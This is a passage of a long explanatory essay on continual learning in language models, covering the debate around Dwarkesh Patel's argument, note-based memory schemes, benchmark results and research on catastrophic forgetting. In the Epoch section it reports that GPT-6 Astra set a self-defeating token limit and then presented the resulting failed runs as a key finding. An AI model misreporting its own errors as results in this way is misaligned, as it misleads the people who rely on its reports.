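His other objection was that, for most useful tasks, something else limits models before their inability to learn on the job does. In June 2025 they couldn't match what a human programmer did in three hours, and he blamed this mainly on their being poor agents or getting confused. That evidence is now old. In November 2026, Patel reported that AI systems were matching or surpassing humans in fields where results are easy to check, but that he still couldn't use GPT-6 as a video editor. This is roughly what one would expect if the inability to learn on the job had been the main obstacle, although editing also requires a model to watch video closely and judge it well, and GPT-6 may fall short there too.

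Greenblatt's reply does not undermine Patel's description of models that lose much of what they pick up when a session ends, or the premise that people are valuable partly because they learn from so little instruction. Patel's claim that reinforcement learning is the wrong kind of process for such learning is much weaker, because he showed only that it was laborious and needed a lot of data, and both of those can improve. Whether the inability to learn is the main thing holding models back probably varies by job. It is more likely to be the main obstacle in video editing, where the client can't fully explain what he wants, than in programming work that tests can check.

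## The case that the obstacle is small or nearly overcome

Patel's critics think he overstates the problem of continual learning, for two different reasons. Some believe a model never needs to change its weights while deployed, because long contexts, good notes and a new version every few months will serve the same purpose. Others agree with him that the weights have to change, but expect developers to manage it soon. Copies that learn through notes can pool what they learn by sharing files, but if they learn in weights, a developer has to combine the changes.

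### Notes, long contexts and new versions

Nathan Lambert, who writes the AI newsletter Interconnects, replied to Patel in *Contra Dwarkesh on Continual Learning* (2025). He considered that year's models to be AGI already, and he thought the lack of continual learning wouldn't slow further progress. He called continual learning "the ultimate algorithmic nerd snipe", a puzzle so attractive that researchers work on it whether or not they need the answer. He wrote that if developers simply keep scaling up their systems, the result will be indistinguishable from the way humans learn. He expects someone to solve continual learning eventually, but he thinks the solution will produce a new type of AI and matter little to language models.

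"Indistinguishable" is a reasonable standard for a customer. The wholesaler's bookkeeper can't see the model's weights and cares only whether tomorrow's copy books freight correctly.

Mowshowitz, in *Dwarkesh Patel on Continual Learning*, grants that nobody has solved the problem but thinks users have barely tried the alternatives. If four rewritten paragraphs teach a model Patel's style, Patel could collect good examples and load them at the start of every session. If Claude Code keeps undoing an optimisation, someone could explain the optimisation in a comment beside the code, where the next copy will see it. Mowshowitz says he doesn't know whether that works yet.

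Mowshowitz also disputes the saxophone story. A model, he argues, can take in hundreds of thousands of tokens of instructions, look up far more, and build its own tools. Its teacher can reset it to the same starting state and try new instructions as often as he likes. Mowshowitz is confident that, with enough work, he could write a program that makes a robot play the saxophone essentially perfectly. The robot example helps his case because a program is the easiest kind of lesson to share, since every copy can run it immediately without changing any weights. But somebody has to write the skill as a program, and nobody knows how to do that for Patel's taste in video edits.

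Mowshowitz also argues that hardly any company has invested as much in teaching a model one job as goes into training a person. Many employees cost more than they bring in for years, and he quotes an estimate by Claude Opus that people spend an hour learning for every two hours they work. He thinks companies will invest more as the payoff grows, and he would be inclined to bet that AI will learn details and preferences as well as a person does by 2032. Patel gave even odds of this happening by that date.

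*Prosaic Continual Learning*, a blog post from early 2026, turns the same idea into a procedure:

1. A copy does a task with everything it has gathered, perhaps a dozen novels' worth of text, in its context.
2. When it finishes, it writes short memories that later copies should always see, such as the company's preferred language. It also writes detailed documentation of what it did and learned.
3. The next copy starts with the memories in its context and consults the documentation when it needs to.
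4. When the developer releases a better model, that model inherits the memories and documentation, improves and shortens them, and carries on.

The post includes an illustrative calculation. If the context holds a million tokens and a task needs half of them, 500,000 remain for memories. Ten tasks a day, each adding 1,000 tokens of memories, would fill that space in

500,000 ÷ (10 × 1,000) = 50 days

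by which time a new version might be out. With only 1,000 tokens of new memories a day, the space would last 500 days.

A copy would probably have problems well before it ran out of space. Its 500,000 tokens of memories would fill many thousands of lines, far more than the 200 that Anthropic advises for an instruction file. The bigger worry in the post is the quality of the notes. To write a useful memory, a model has to work out what it knows that a fresh copy wouldn't, and predict how that copy will react to the note. Models have been bad at both. The post reports that Kimi K2.5, a Chinese model, kept bringing up notes that had nothing to do with the conversation.

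The author suggests training this skill with reinforcement learning. After one copy finishes a task and writes its notes, other copies attempt further tasks with those notes, and the training software rewards

combined score on the tasks − λ × length of the notes

where λ sets the penalty for length. About nine in ten of the later tasks would resemble the original one, and most of the rest would be unrelated, so that models also learned when to ignore a note. The author had not tried this. If it worked, every copy would become better at learning from notes, although each firm's notes would remain its own.

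The post accepts that a model becomes more intelligent only when the developer trains the next version, but argues that this is no great loss, since human adults keep learning without becoming more intelligent. This argument leaves out skill. A saxophonist gains something from a year of practice that she couldn't write down for a successor and that doesn't raise her general intelligence. Patel thinks notes can't replace this kind of learning.

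Notes can also reach the weights indirectly. One commenter on the post pointed out that if people publish their documentation, developers will collect it from the web and train later models on it. This takes a while, and in early 2026 the commenter was using a version of Claude Opus whose training data ended in May 2025. It also works only if the notes are published, and the wholesaler is unlikely to publish its supplier invoices.

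The author adds that if the gap between versions shrank from 50 days to a day or an hour, the scheme would be functionally identical to continual learning. It would then closely resemble Kokotajlo's daily fine-tuning, and the developer would again have to worry about damaging the model's earlier abilities.

### Forecasts that learning in weights is close

In August 2025 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said the company had "some evidence" that continual learning was another problem "not as difficult as it seems", as quoted by Transformer. Sholto Douglas, a researcher at Anthropic, predicted on the No Priors podcast that "continual learning gets solved in a satisfying way" in 2026, according to gu-log's *Anthropic Researcher's Bold 2026 Prediction* (2026).

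Outsiders can't easily assess Amodei's remark because he doesn't describe the evidence or say whether the learning would take place in weights. *Prosaic Continual Learning* says he discussed the notes-and-context approach on Patel's podcast, so he may have meant that. Douglas's word "satisfying" is also vague, since good memory files might satisfy a customer but certainly wouldn't satisfy Sutton.

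*Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?*, a post from January 2026, gives more technical reasons to expect learning in weights. An overhang here is a stock of techniques that developers could use but haven't yet put into their main models. The post describes two Google designs that might carry what a model learns from its context into its weights.

One of them, Titans, adds a small memory network to the model. It stores associations between a key and a value, roughly a cue and what should follow it. When the text contains something surprising, the software adjusts the memory network while the model is in use. Leaving out a momentum term, with m for the memory's weights and ℓ for its error in recalling the association, the update is

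m ← (1 − α)m − η ∇ℓ(m)

In Titans, the number α sets how fast old memories fade, and η sets how strongly the network records new ones. The system learns to choose both values during training, before release. On a test that requires combining facts scattered through a long text, a fine-tuned version of Titans stayed above 90% accuracy at a million tokens.

The same researchers then built Hope on Nested Learning, the design that Liu thought probably just made a model forget a little less. Its blocks of weights update at different speeds. In one experiment, a model learned two little-known languages, Manchu and Kalamang, one after the other, and with the extra blocks it retained nearly all it had learned of the first.

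The largest Titans model had 760 million weights and the largest Hope model 1.3 billion, while the leading models have more than a trillion. The researchers also fitted some of Hope's blocks to an existing model with eight billion weights. Ali Behrouz, the lead author, told an investor that this work might be enough for continual learning, "but I doubt that". Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, guessed that the field was three to five big papers away from it.

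Neither design would pool experience by itself. Separate weights for each customer would also lose the savings from serving many requests at once, so the post predicts that in the earliest uses, a developer will compute an update offline and share it among many users. The developer would still have to choose which experience to include and combine it, but the post's experiments only test how well a single model remembers what it has read.

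Less than a month of 2026 remains, and Douglas's forecast looks likely to fail if he meant learning in weights. In May, *What are the real problems of continual learning?*, an essay by the AI researcher Andrew Lampinen, still described humans as better than AI at continual learning. In August, Patel was still writing on the Dwarkesh Podcast site about what would change "by the time continual learning works". If improved notes count, the forecast is harder to judge, and the best evidence is what models with fixed weights can now do.

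### What models with fixed weights can do

AI models now often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, well beyond the three-hour limit Greenblatt described in June 2025. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* (2026) reports that the model of that name helped solve long-standing open problems in mathematics and scored 98% on the hardest level of FrontierMath, a test of advanced mathematics. Mowshowitz's *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (2026) credits Claude Fable 5.2 with solving two open problems in theoretical physics.

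Long tasks involve learning. A model working on a proof learns which approaches fail and uses that an hour later, and a programming agent learns its way around unfamiliar code. The overhang post notes that METR, which measures how long a task AI can complete, allowed models up to eight million tokens per task when Claude Opus 4.5 had a context window of 200,000. A copy that used the full allowance would have to condense its work many times. Success on such tasks suggests that summaries can preserve enough to finish a programming task, which is more than Patel expected, but it doesn't show that the copy would be better prepared for its next project.

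The evidence that models can learn quickly is also stronger than it was. ARC-AGI-3 puts a model into unfamiliar environments and counts the actions it needs to work out what to do. GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9%, and Greg Kamradt of the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, says the model beat the human baseline for efficiency on 96% of the levels. The test is close to Patel's proposal to measure how fast a model masters an unfamiliar video game. The result is evidence against Sutskever's suggestion that people are simply better learners, at least in small environments that respond to every move. It is not evidence that a model can learn as efficiently from a client who responds once a week.

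Results from a longer game are more mixed. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describe tests on Slay the Spire, a strategy game. In six months the best models went from struggling to beat it to winning over 90% of runs at the basic difficulty. The improvement came from new models, as Lambert would expect. The game's sequel came out this year, so the models know less about it. At its hardest level, GPT-6 Astra won 35% of runs, against an estimated 95% for top human players. Those players have practised for many runs and kept what they learned, so the comparison doesn't separate talent from experience.

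The research group Epoch AI has tested models on its own staff's work. Hong (2026) reported in November, in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, that none of six models, including the two that lead Epoch's overall index of AI capabilities, met the group's standard for employees on any task.

*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) illustrates that standard with an earlier round of tests. Models did tasks such as designing graphics and planning research, and were graded on the criteria Epoch would use to judge an employee. A score of 100% meant that Epoch could safely hand over the task. The leading score in that round was 65%, a level at which an editor would reject the work or send it back. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set a token limit so low that 22% of the runs produced no answer, then reported those failures as a key finding about the models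 it was testing.

"None on any task" sounds a little worse than it is, because Epoch had removed a basic chart-making task that Claude Fable 5.1 usually did acceptably on the first try. The test is also weak evidence about learning on the job. Each model got about the same background information as a new employee, one attempt and no human help, so Epoch was comparing a first day's work with that of people who had been there longer. Nobody gave GPT-6 Astra a note about the token limit and another experiment to run. A note might have fixed that mistake, though perhaps not the poor judgement behind it.

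One failure does bear on whether notes are enough. Hong and colleagues gave Claude Fable 5.1 many examples of Epoch's graphic style, and it still produced a cluttered chart, while an Epoch designer made a clean, simple one. Mowshowitz advised Patel to load good examples into the context, but doing so wasn't enough in this case. Hong and colleagues also found that models are generally weak at picking up patterns from examples.

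Ethan Mollick's judgement in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* (2026) fits this uneven record. He calls the model "almost" AGI, defining AGI as being as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks on a computer. He says this definition leaves out most actual jobs, in which using a computer is only one task among many. These results favour Lambert's claim that AI progress doesn't have to wait for continual learning, but they give much weaker support to the claim that notes can turn a capable newcomer into an experienced colleague.

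### Leaving the problem to AI researchers that are themselves AI

Tom Davidson thinks AI systems may solve the problem themselves. In Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026), he accepts that today's methods would need a huge amount of data to learn every job. But he expects AI to match human researchers at AI research while still learning less efficiently than they do, because it will be faster, more knowledgeable and far more numerous. AI progress would then speed up sharply inside a data centre and produce, among other things, an algorithm that learns from as few examples as a person does, or fewer.

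That algorithm would have to work on jobs unlike anything in the data centre. Davidson argues that trained networks transfer badly to new subjects but learning algorithms transfer well. A network trained on chess can't play Go, yet AlphaZero, the algorithm behind it, mastered both games. Evolution shaped human learning for hunting on the savanna, and people now use it for string theory. Chess and Go have fixed rules and a clear winner, while work for a client with half-formed preferences has neither. The human example is stronger than AlphaZero because people do learn from such clients.

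Davidson considers several possible techniques, so his argument doesn't depend on any one of them. AI researchers could improve how they train models from scratch, though he is unsure that this alone would match people. They could extend in-context learning so that a model stores abstract "thoughts" as well as words, or have AI turn a little real experience into a lot of practice material. They could also look for an entirely new approach.

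Collecting the experience would then be quick, if people cooperated. If a thousand workers in each occupation recorded their screens and wore cameras, they would supply over 300 years of experience per occupation in four months. Skills specific to one job would take longer, because the AI would have to shadow the one person who has them. Companies might also refuse because they fear training their competitors' AI. Davidson suggests exclusive deals in which a company's data improves only its own version of the model, though he acknowledges this would be slower than pooling data across firms.

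The argument depends on AI research being easier to automate than ordinary jobs. Davidson concedes that a shortage of suitable data could significantly delay even that, although he would be surprised if it more than doubled the time needed. The argument also depends on progress continuing to accelerate while the supply of computing power grows slowly, and he says a lack of computing power could "very plausibly" prevent this. If all of this goes well, he guesses that AI in competitive industries will learn most work within a further year. Patel once rejected a similar idea but now mostly accepts it. Forethought gives a reason to expect a solution later, but no evidence that one exists now.

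### Four points in dispute

Much of the disagreement about whether copies can learn on the job and share the results comes down to four questions of fact.

1. Does new training still destroy old abilities? Kokotajlo's daily fine-tuning requires the damage to be small or easy to repair. Sutton thinks a cure needs a different training algorithm, and Javed would build the model from scratch around it.

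2. How much can contexts and notes do in place of changes to the weights? Lambert and *Prosaic Continual Learning* say nearly everything that matters in practice. Patel says that some skills have to go into the weights.

3. Can one set of weights hold what many copies have learned? Hinton would average the copies' changes, and Patel expects developers to work out how to merge separately updated models. Javed expects the copies to grow into different minds.

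4. Do models get better at their work when developers retrain them on real use? Patel expects the company with the most users to pull ahead. Greenblatt warns that models can't yet judge their own work reliably under training pressure. Lambert fears what companies would do with a rapid, personalised feedback loop, and compares it to social media. Developers such as Cursor have already begun retraining on use, so there is a record to check.

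## Whether new training still destroys old knowledge

Whether Kokotajlo's daily fine-tuning could work depends largely on forgetting. Forgetting is easiest to follow in a model with two weights, because you can check the arithmetic by hand.

### Forgetting in a model with two weights

Suppose a model predicts a number by multiplying each of two inputs by a weight and adding the results:

prediction = w·x = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂

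Task A has the input (1, 1) and the target 2. If both weights start at zero, training raises them equally and stops at w = (1, 1), which predicts 2.

Task B has the input (1, 0) and the target 3. Its second input is zero, so training on B alone doesn't change the second weight. It raises the first weight until the model gets B right, at w = (3, 1). But the model now predicts 3 + 1 = 4 on task A, twice the correct answer. The training program measured only the error on B, so nothing kept the error on A from growing.

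How much damage each step does depends on how far the tasks overlap:

change in A's prediction = η × (B's target − B's prediction) × (x_A · x_B)

Here the overlap, x_A · x_B, is 1×1 + 1×0 = 1. If A's input had been (0, 1), the overlap would have been 0, and training on B could not have affected A.

The weights w = (3, −1) get both tasks right, so the tasks don't conflict. Training on B alone doesn't find this solution because any model with a first weight of 3 does equally well on B, and the program stops at the first one it reaches.

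Replay does find it. At (3, 1), the prediction for the old example from A is too high, so training on that example lowers both weights. Training on B then raises the first weight again, while the second keeps falling until it reaches −1.

A developer who no longer has A's data could instead penalise the model for moving away from its old weights. With a penalty of strength 1 on both weights, training minimises

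½(w₁ − 3)² + ½[(w₁ − 1)² + (w₂ − 1)²]

The minimum is at w = (2, 1), where the model predicts 3 on task A and 2 on task B, so it is wrong by 1 on each. The model forgets half as much as it would without the penalty, but it only half learns the new task.

### Replay and elastic weight consolidation

Psychologists noticed the problem long before large language models existed. In 1989 Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen taught a small neural network 17 sums that added one, then 17 that added two. After a single round of practice on the second set, the network could no longer answer the first set properly. It even got worse at 1 + 2 and 2 + 1, which were in both sets. McCloskey and Cohen tried a larger network, smaller steps and several other changes, but none helped enough.

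Children don't forget the ones in arithmetic when they learn the twos. In *Why There Are Complementary Learning Systems in the Hippocampus and Neocortex*, McClelland, McNaughton and O'Reilly (1995) proposed that the brain avoids this kind of forgetting by using two memory systems. The hippocampus stores a new experience quickly and later reinstates it in the neocortex, where the connections change a little each time. These small changes accumulate to form long-term memory. The brain can spread the repetitions out among other experiences, so the neocortex never has to learn one subject alone. A developer could do something similar by recording each day's sessions and training on them at night, mixed with older material.

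Replay takes more compute as the record grows. If a developer replayed every earlier day's material in full each night, after a year it would have trained on 66,795 days' worth of records to learn 365 days' worth. A developer would replay a sample instead, but a sample can easily leave out examples of a rare ability, and nobody may notice the loss until a customer needs that ability.

Kirkpatrick, Pascanu and colleagues (2016), in *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks*, looked for a way to protect old tasks without storing their data. They call their method elastic weight consolidation. It ties each weight to its old value with a kind of spring, which is stiffer for weights that mattered more to the old task. While the network learns task B, training minimises

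L(θ) = L_B(θ) + Σᵢ (λ/2) Fᵢ (θᵢ − θ*_A,ᵢ)²

L_B is the error on task B, θ*_A,ᵢ is the value of weight i after training on task A, and λ sets how much the old task counts. Fᵢ, which comes from a statistic called the Fisher information, estimates how sharply the error on A would rise if weight i changed.

This works better than an equal penalty when some weights hardly matter to the old task. Suppose A's input had been (0.1, 1) and its target 1.1, so that (1, 1) was still a solution. The first weight would then have F = 0.01, and training on B could raise it to about 2.98. The prediction for B would be nearly right, and the prediction for A would be off by only about 0.2. An equal penalty would still have stopped the first weight at 2.

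In the original example, though, elastic weight consolidation does no better than the equal penalty. Both weights affect A equally, so F is 1 for each and the result is again (2, 1). A requires only that the two weights add up to 2, so raising one by 2 does no harm if the other falls by 2. The formula can't account for this because it scores each weight separately. A full table of how every pair of weights interacts would lead to (3, −1), but for a trillion weights the table would have 10²⁴ entries, so Kirkpatrick and colleagues keep only its diagonal.

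Elastic weight consolidation still helped a good deal in practice. In one experiment, an agent trained on ten Atari games in turn. A total score of 10 meant it played all of them at human level or better. With ordinary training, the agent never learned to play more than one game at a time, and its total stayed below 1. With elastic weight consolidation, it learned several. The agent also had a few weights reserved for each game and replayed recent play from the game it was learning, so the improvement did not come from the penalty alone.

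### Losing the ability to learn

Long training can also damage a network's ability to learn anything new, a problem researchers call loss of plasticity. Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia, Sutton and colleagues (2024) demonstrated it in *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning* using ImageNet, a large collection of labelled pictures. They paired up its 1,000 categories to make a long series of equally hard tasks, such as telling cats from houses. For each task, they trained the network on 1,200 pictures and tested it on 200 others.

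The network got up to 88% right on the early tasks. By the 2,000th task, it did little better than a much simpler linear network, and with some step sizes it did worse. In related experiments, many of the network's units had stopped responding or had become nearly the same as other units.

Their remedy, continual backpropagation, tracks how much each unit contributes during ordinary training and occasionally restarts one of the least useful with random incoming weights. The restarted unit's outgoing weights begin at zero, so it doesn't disturb what the network already does, and it can't be restarted again for a while, which gives it time to become useful. In one experiment, about one unit in the last layer was restarted every 200 updates. The networks kept their ability to learn. On the ImageNet tasks, penalising large weights also worked for at least 5,000 tasks, though not quite as well.

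It's unclear how much of this applies to language models. Dohare and colleagues said that studying them systematically would cost too much, and that the loss may not occur at all over a small number of tasks. At one round of training a day, 2,000 rounds would take five and a half years. Each task in their experiments also involved about 3,000 updates and was unrelated to the previous task, which is harsher than a night's training on more invoices.

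In *What are the real problems of continual learning?*, Lampinen mentions researchers who think that such abrupt switches between tasks are themselves the cause, and that gradual change may do little harm. He adds that language models already use two common techniques that reduce the loss: weight decay, which keeps weights small, and layer normalisation, which keeps signals inside the network in a steady range. Dohare and colleagues' results support him on weight decay, but normalisation made the loss worse in their networks, so developers can't assume that standard practice solves the problem.

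### Large models forget less

Lampinen thinks the field worried too much about forgetting because it studied small networks for so long. His best evidence is how developers already build language models. A model goes through pre-training, then more selective training, fine-tuning and several kinds of reinforcement learning. These stages use very different material, and he points out that the procedure wouldn't work if each one erased what the model had learned in the one before.

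Size is a large part of his explanation. In wider networks, the weight changes that different tasks require are sparser and closer to perpendicular, so the overlap term in the two-weight example gets closer to zero. Two random directions in n dimensions typically have an overlap of about 1/√n relative to their lengths, which is one part in a thousand for a million dimensions. Real tasks don't point in random directions, since French and bookkeeping both use arithmetic and grammar. A developer also wouldn't want them to be entirely separate, because the same overlap lets practice at one task improve another.

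Pre-trained models also forget less than models trained from scratch, and Lampinen reports that this advantage grows with model size. He also cites experiments in which a network's scores on an old task collapsed while its inner layers still held much of the relevant information. Retraining only the output layers then restored much of the lost performance. A developer may therefore be able to repair the damage for much less than the original training cost, though customers who use the model before the repair would still get worse results on old tasks.

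Lin, Zettlemoyer and colleagues (2025), in *Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning*, draw nearly the opposite lesson from the same multi-stage training. They say that each added stage makes replay "an increasingly difficult and delicate strategy", because the developer has to preserve what every earlier stage taught. Both readings are reasonable. Developers can train a model through several drastic changes of material, but they spend months choosing the mixture, testing the result and redoing stages that went wrong. Their success is therefore weak evidence that a model could keep its abilities through hundreds of nightly rounds of training with nobody making adjustments. O'Neill's report that models start to lose general abilities after several hundred small updates for one customer suggests that it might not.

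Lampinen says only that larger models and pre-training have substantially reduced forgetting but not eliminated it. He thinks models are now weakest at building on what they know. A mathematician who has learned hundreds of concepts learns the next one faster and may come to understand the old ones better. Language models have trained on vastly more tasks than any mathematician, yet they don't reliably learn an entirely new field that efficiently.

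### Why reinforcement learning does less damage

The training method also affects how much a model forgets. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) trained a model with three billion weights to do mathematics, answer chemistry questions or use software tools. For each task, they used both supervised fine-tuning, in which the model imitates worked answers, and reinforcement learning. They trained dozens of versions with different settings to compare models that had learned the new task equally well.

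Reinforcement learning left the scores on six older benchmarks almost unchanged. Supervised fine-tuning improved the new skill but weakened the old ones. This tradeoff was worst in mathematics, where even a small gain came with a sharp decline in the old skills.

Shenfeld and colleagues then looked for a measurement that would predict how much a model forgot. The best was the KL divergence, which compares the model's answers on the new task before and after training:

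KL = average over x of Σ_y π₀(y | x) log [π₀(y | x) / π(y | x)]

Here x is a request from the new task, y is a possible answer, and π₀ and π give the probabilities of answers before and after training. The result is zero if the probabilities haven't changed, and it gets large when answers that were likely before training become unlikely.

In experiments with a small image network, this KL measurement accounted for 96% of the variation in forgetting, while the best measure of how far the weights had moved accounted for 58%. For the language models, KL accounted for 71%. Distance is also a poor guide in the two-weight example, where the solution that keeps task A, (3, −1), is further from the starting point than the one that ruins it, (3, 1). But both solutions give the same answer on task B, so comparing answers on B wouldn't distinguish them either. KL is therefore a useful rule of thumb,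 and Shenfeld and colleagues acknowledge that they don't know why it works.

They do have a good explanation for why reinforcement learning scores well on it. The model generates answers that were already fairly likely, and training makes the successful ones more likely. In supervised fine-tuning, the model is trained to copy a supplied answer even if it could have generated a good one itself.

In one experiment, a network had to show whether a pictured digit was even or odd, and it could do so by naming any digit of the right kind. Supervised fine-tuning on the correct labels closest to the answers the network already tended to give caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning did. The choice of answers to train on is therefore what protects old abilities, and a developer could get the benefit without reinforcement learning.

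The same conservatism makes some lessons hard to teach. If the wholesaler's copy chose the right freight code once in ten thousand attempts, reinforcement learning would rarely have a success to reinforce. This fits O'Neill's remark that the method adds little new knowledge. If the model would never produce a fact on its own, the developer has to supply it.

### Self-distillation

Self-distillation puts the new information in the teacher's context. The student trains on answers it wrote itself, so it stays close to its existing behavior. On a test of choosing the right software tool, a seven-billion-weight model got 42% right unaided and 100% when Shenfeld and colleagues gave it a relevant demonstration. With the demonstration, its outputs were also about half as far from the original model's, measured by KL divergence, as those of a model trained by imitation.

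In experiments from 2026, one model learned to answer chemistry questions, use tools and reason about medicine, one after another. It kept each skill while learning the next when trained with self-distillation, but with supervised fine-tuning its score on each skill fell as soon as training moved on.

They also taught the model about natural disasters that happened after its training data ended, using about 200,000 tokens of Wikipedia articles. Before this additional training, it got none of the questions about these disasters right.

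| Method | Every detail correct | Indirect questions correct |
|---|---|---|
| Further training on the articles alone | 9% | 7% |
| Supervised fine-tuning on questions and answers | 80% | 80% |
| Self-distillation | 89% | 98% |
| The right article in the context, no training | 91% | 100% |

An indirect question might be "Which countries needed international aid that year?", which no single article answers. After self-distillation, the model answered indirect questions almost as well as when it was given the right article, so it had learned the facts well enough to use them in new ways.

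Larger models gained more from self-distillation. On chemistry, it scored below supervised fine-tuning at three billion weights, but four points above it at seven billion and seven points above it at 14 billion. A bigger model makes better use of the demonstration, so it is a better teacher. If the trend continues, the method should suit the leading models well, though the trend would have to hold from 14 billion weights to around a trillion.

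*Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (2026) presents similar results for programming. Its new method, SDPO, gave a better balance between learning new problems and forgetting than GRPO, a widely used form of reinforcement learning. Models trained by supervised fine-tuning on the teacher's successful answers learned less and forgot more, which again suggests that students should train on their own answers.

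Shenfeld and colleagues' method used about 2.5 times as much computation as supervised fine-tuning and took four times as long. The student models still lost some old abilities, and they occasionally began answers with phrases like "Based on the text..." when there was no text. The method also depended on expert demonstrations, whereas developers mostly collect ordinary user conversations from deployed copies. Shenfeld and colleagues leave learning from such conversations to future work.

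### Changing only a few memory slots

Another way to protect old knowledge is to leave most of the weights unchanged. In a model with 1.3 billion weights, Lin and colleagues replaced one layer with a memory of a million slots. For each token, the model looks up only a few dozen slots in each of four parallel searches. Training on new text changes the slots that the new text uses heavily and other text rarely uses.

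To find those slots, they borrowed a formula from search engines, which use it to pick out the words that are most distinctive of a document:

score of slot i = (slot i's share of all lookups in the new text) × log [(N + 1) / (nᵢ + 1)]

N is the number of batches of ordinary text in a reference sample, which Lin and colleagues set at 1,000, and nᵢ is the number of those batches that used slot i. A slot used in all 1,000 batches gets log(1) = 0, so its score is zero however often the new text uses it. This protects slots that probably do something general, such as handling grammar. A slot used in none of the batches has its share multiplied by about 6.9. Training then changes only the 500 slots with the highest scores.

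Lin and colleagues taught the model 1,000 trivia facts one at a time, rewording each fact many times to fill a batch. They then tested it on a separate set of general-knowledge questions. Its score fell by 89% after ordinary fine-tuning of all the weights, 71% with a LoRA adapter, and 11% with sparse memory fine-tuning. The model learned the new facts at least as well with sparse memory fine-tuning as with the other two methods.

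The adapter's 71% is a reason for caution. A developer can remove an adapter and get the old model back, but while it is attached, it changes the model's answers to everything, including questions unrelated to the new facts.

How much the model forgot also depended on which slots the training changed. The same memory model forgot badly when Lin and colleagues fine-tuned every weight. When they chose slots only by how often the new text used them, the model learned about as much as when they also checked ordinary text, but it forgot more.

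*Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning* provides evidence about learning facts, which a system could also look up in stored notes. Lin and colleagues hope the method will eventually help with skills such as programming, where looking things up helps less, but they had not tested that or tried larger models. *Improving Sparse Memory Finetuning* (2026) shows that developers can add such memory layers to a model after pre-training. The resulting models adapted quickly with little forgetting, while ordinary fine-tuning taught them less and badly damaged their mathematical reasoning. Because the approach works with existing models, it is more practical than Javed's, which requires training a new model from scratch.

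### Eight methods compared

Most of these results come from people testing their own methods. *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* (2026), from UC Berkeley and elsewhere, compared eight methods, mostly on Qwen3-8B, a model with about eight billion weights.

| Method | What it changes | How |
|---|---|---|
| GEPA | Instructions in the context | Software rewrites the instructions and keeps the versions that score best |
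| ACE | A written playbook | Software adds, keeps or drops entries |
| SFT | All weights | Supervised fine-tuning on correct answers |
| SDFT | All weights | Self-distillation, with the model from the previous stage as teacher |
| GRPO | All weights | Reinforcement learning that compares several attempts at each question |
| SDPO | All weights | Training on pairs of better and worse answers |
| Cartridges | A small added memory | Training compresses documents into it while the main weights stay fixed |
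| In-place TTT | Some weights, temporarily | Software adjusts them for each input, then resets them |

Two of the names are slightly misleading. The comparison describes SDPO as learning from pairs of answers, but the original SDPO was a form of self-distillation. For SDFT, the comparison used the model from the end of the previous stage as the teacher, while Shenfeld and colleagues mostly used a running average of the student, which updates as the student learns. A poor result here may therefore not count against the original methods.

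Each model went through a series of K stages, and after each one the researchers tested it on all of them. If R_{i,k} is the score on stage k's test after training on stage i, then backward transfer is

BWT = [1 / (K − 1)] × Σ (R_{K,k} − R_{k,k}), summed over k = 1 to K − 1

BWT measures how the score on each earlier stage changed between the end of that stage and the end of the series. A negative number means forgetting. If the two-weight model scores 1 for an exact answer and 0 otherwise, training on A and then B gives a BWT of −1, and replay gives 0. A model that never learned anything would also get 0, so BWT is of little use without knowing how well the model first learned each stage.

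#### Unrelated subjects

The first series covered tool use, then financial questions, then biology, with 500 training examples for each. GEPA raised the financial score by almost 40%, then lost nearly all of that gain when it rewrote the instructions for biology. ACE had the same problem, but less severely. Storing lessons in notes therefore doesn't prevent forgetting if software keeps rewriting the same notes.

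SDFT was the only method that finished with all three scores at or above the untrained model's. SDPO finished above the untrained model in finance and biology. Cartridges and In-place TTT caused less forgetting than the prompt methods but didn't lead to steady improvement.

Each subject required its own answer format, and an answer in the wrong format scored zero. Some of the measured forgetting may therefore be formatting errors, such as a correct financial answer written in the biology format. These errors might still break a customer's software, but they would be much easier to repair than lost knowledge.

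#### Facts that change

The next test measured whether a model could replace an outdated fact. The researchers compared monthly copies of Wikipedia from November 2025 to February 2026. They trained the models on 500 changed facts for each interval and also tested them on facts that had stayed the same.

The term "catastrophic memorizing" has been used for a failure to update the right facts while leaving the others alone. Methods that prevent forgetting could cause it. If the correct answer to task A changes from 2 to 5, a penalty for moving the weights will protect 2 as firmly as it did when 2 was correct. Replay has the same weakness. If a wholesaler starts booking freight differently in January, a developer who replays December's invoices will retrain the model on the old rule.

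On the full set of changes, SDFT learned the new facts poorly, and its score on the unchanged ones fell from about 0.30 to 0.15. GEPA learned the most new facts, with a score of 0.24 in the last interval, but its score on the unchanged facts fell from 0.32 to 0.26. GRPO averaged 1.6 points above the untrained model on the new facts and didn't lose the unchanged ones.

Much of that damage came from poor data, since many of the "changes" were only new formatting or reordered lists. When the researchers filtered these out and gave partial credit for partly correct answers, SDFT no longer lost the unchanged facts, but SDFT and SFT still failed to learn the new facts. SDPO and GRPO did slightly better, reaching about 0.22 in the last interval, compared with 0.17 for the untrained model.

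With better data, the models stopped corrupting unchanged facts but still failed to update the changed ones. That failure may be due more to this experiment's setup than to the methods. Each stage involved only about 16 weight updates, with small steps. The researchers also list 500 changed facts for training and 50 for validation without stating whether the 50 were among the 500. If they weren't, the models could not have learned those 50 from the training. When Shenfeld and colleagues trained a model of similar size on many questions about each article, it learned most of the facts it needed with both supervised fine-tuning and self-distillation. Those facts were new, though, so the model had no older answers to replace.

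#### Weak and noisy trends

In a test of slower change, the models read companies' annual reports from 2015 to 2020, one year at a time, and predicted whether each share price would rise or fall over the next 30 days. Even a very good analyst would often get these predictions wrong. GRPO got worse, probably because it rewarded lucky guesses. GEPA and ACE learned nothing that helped with later years, and SFT stayed near chance. SDFT's accuracy on future years rose to about 62%.

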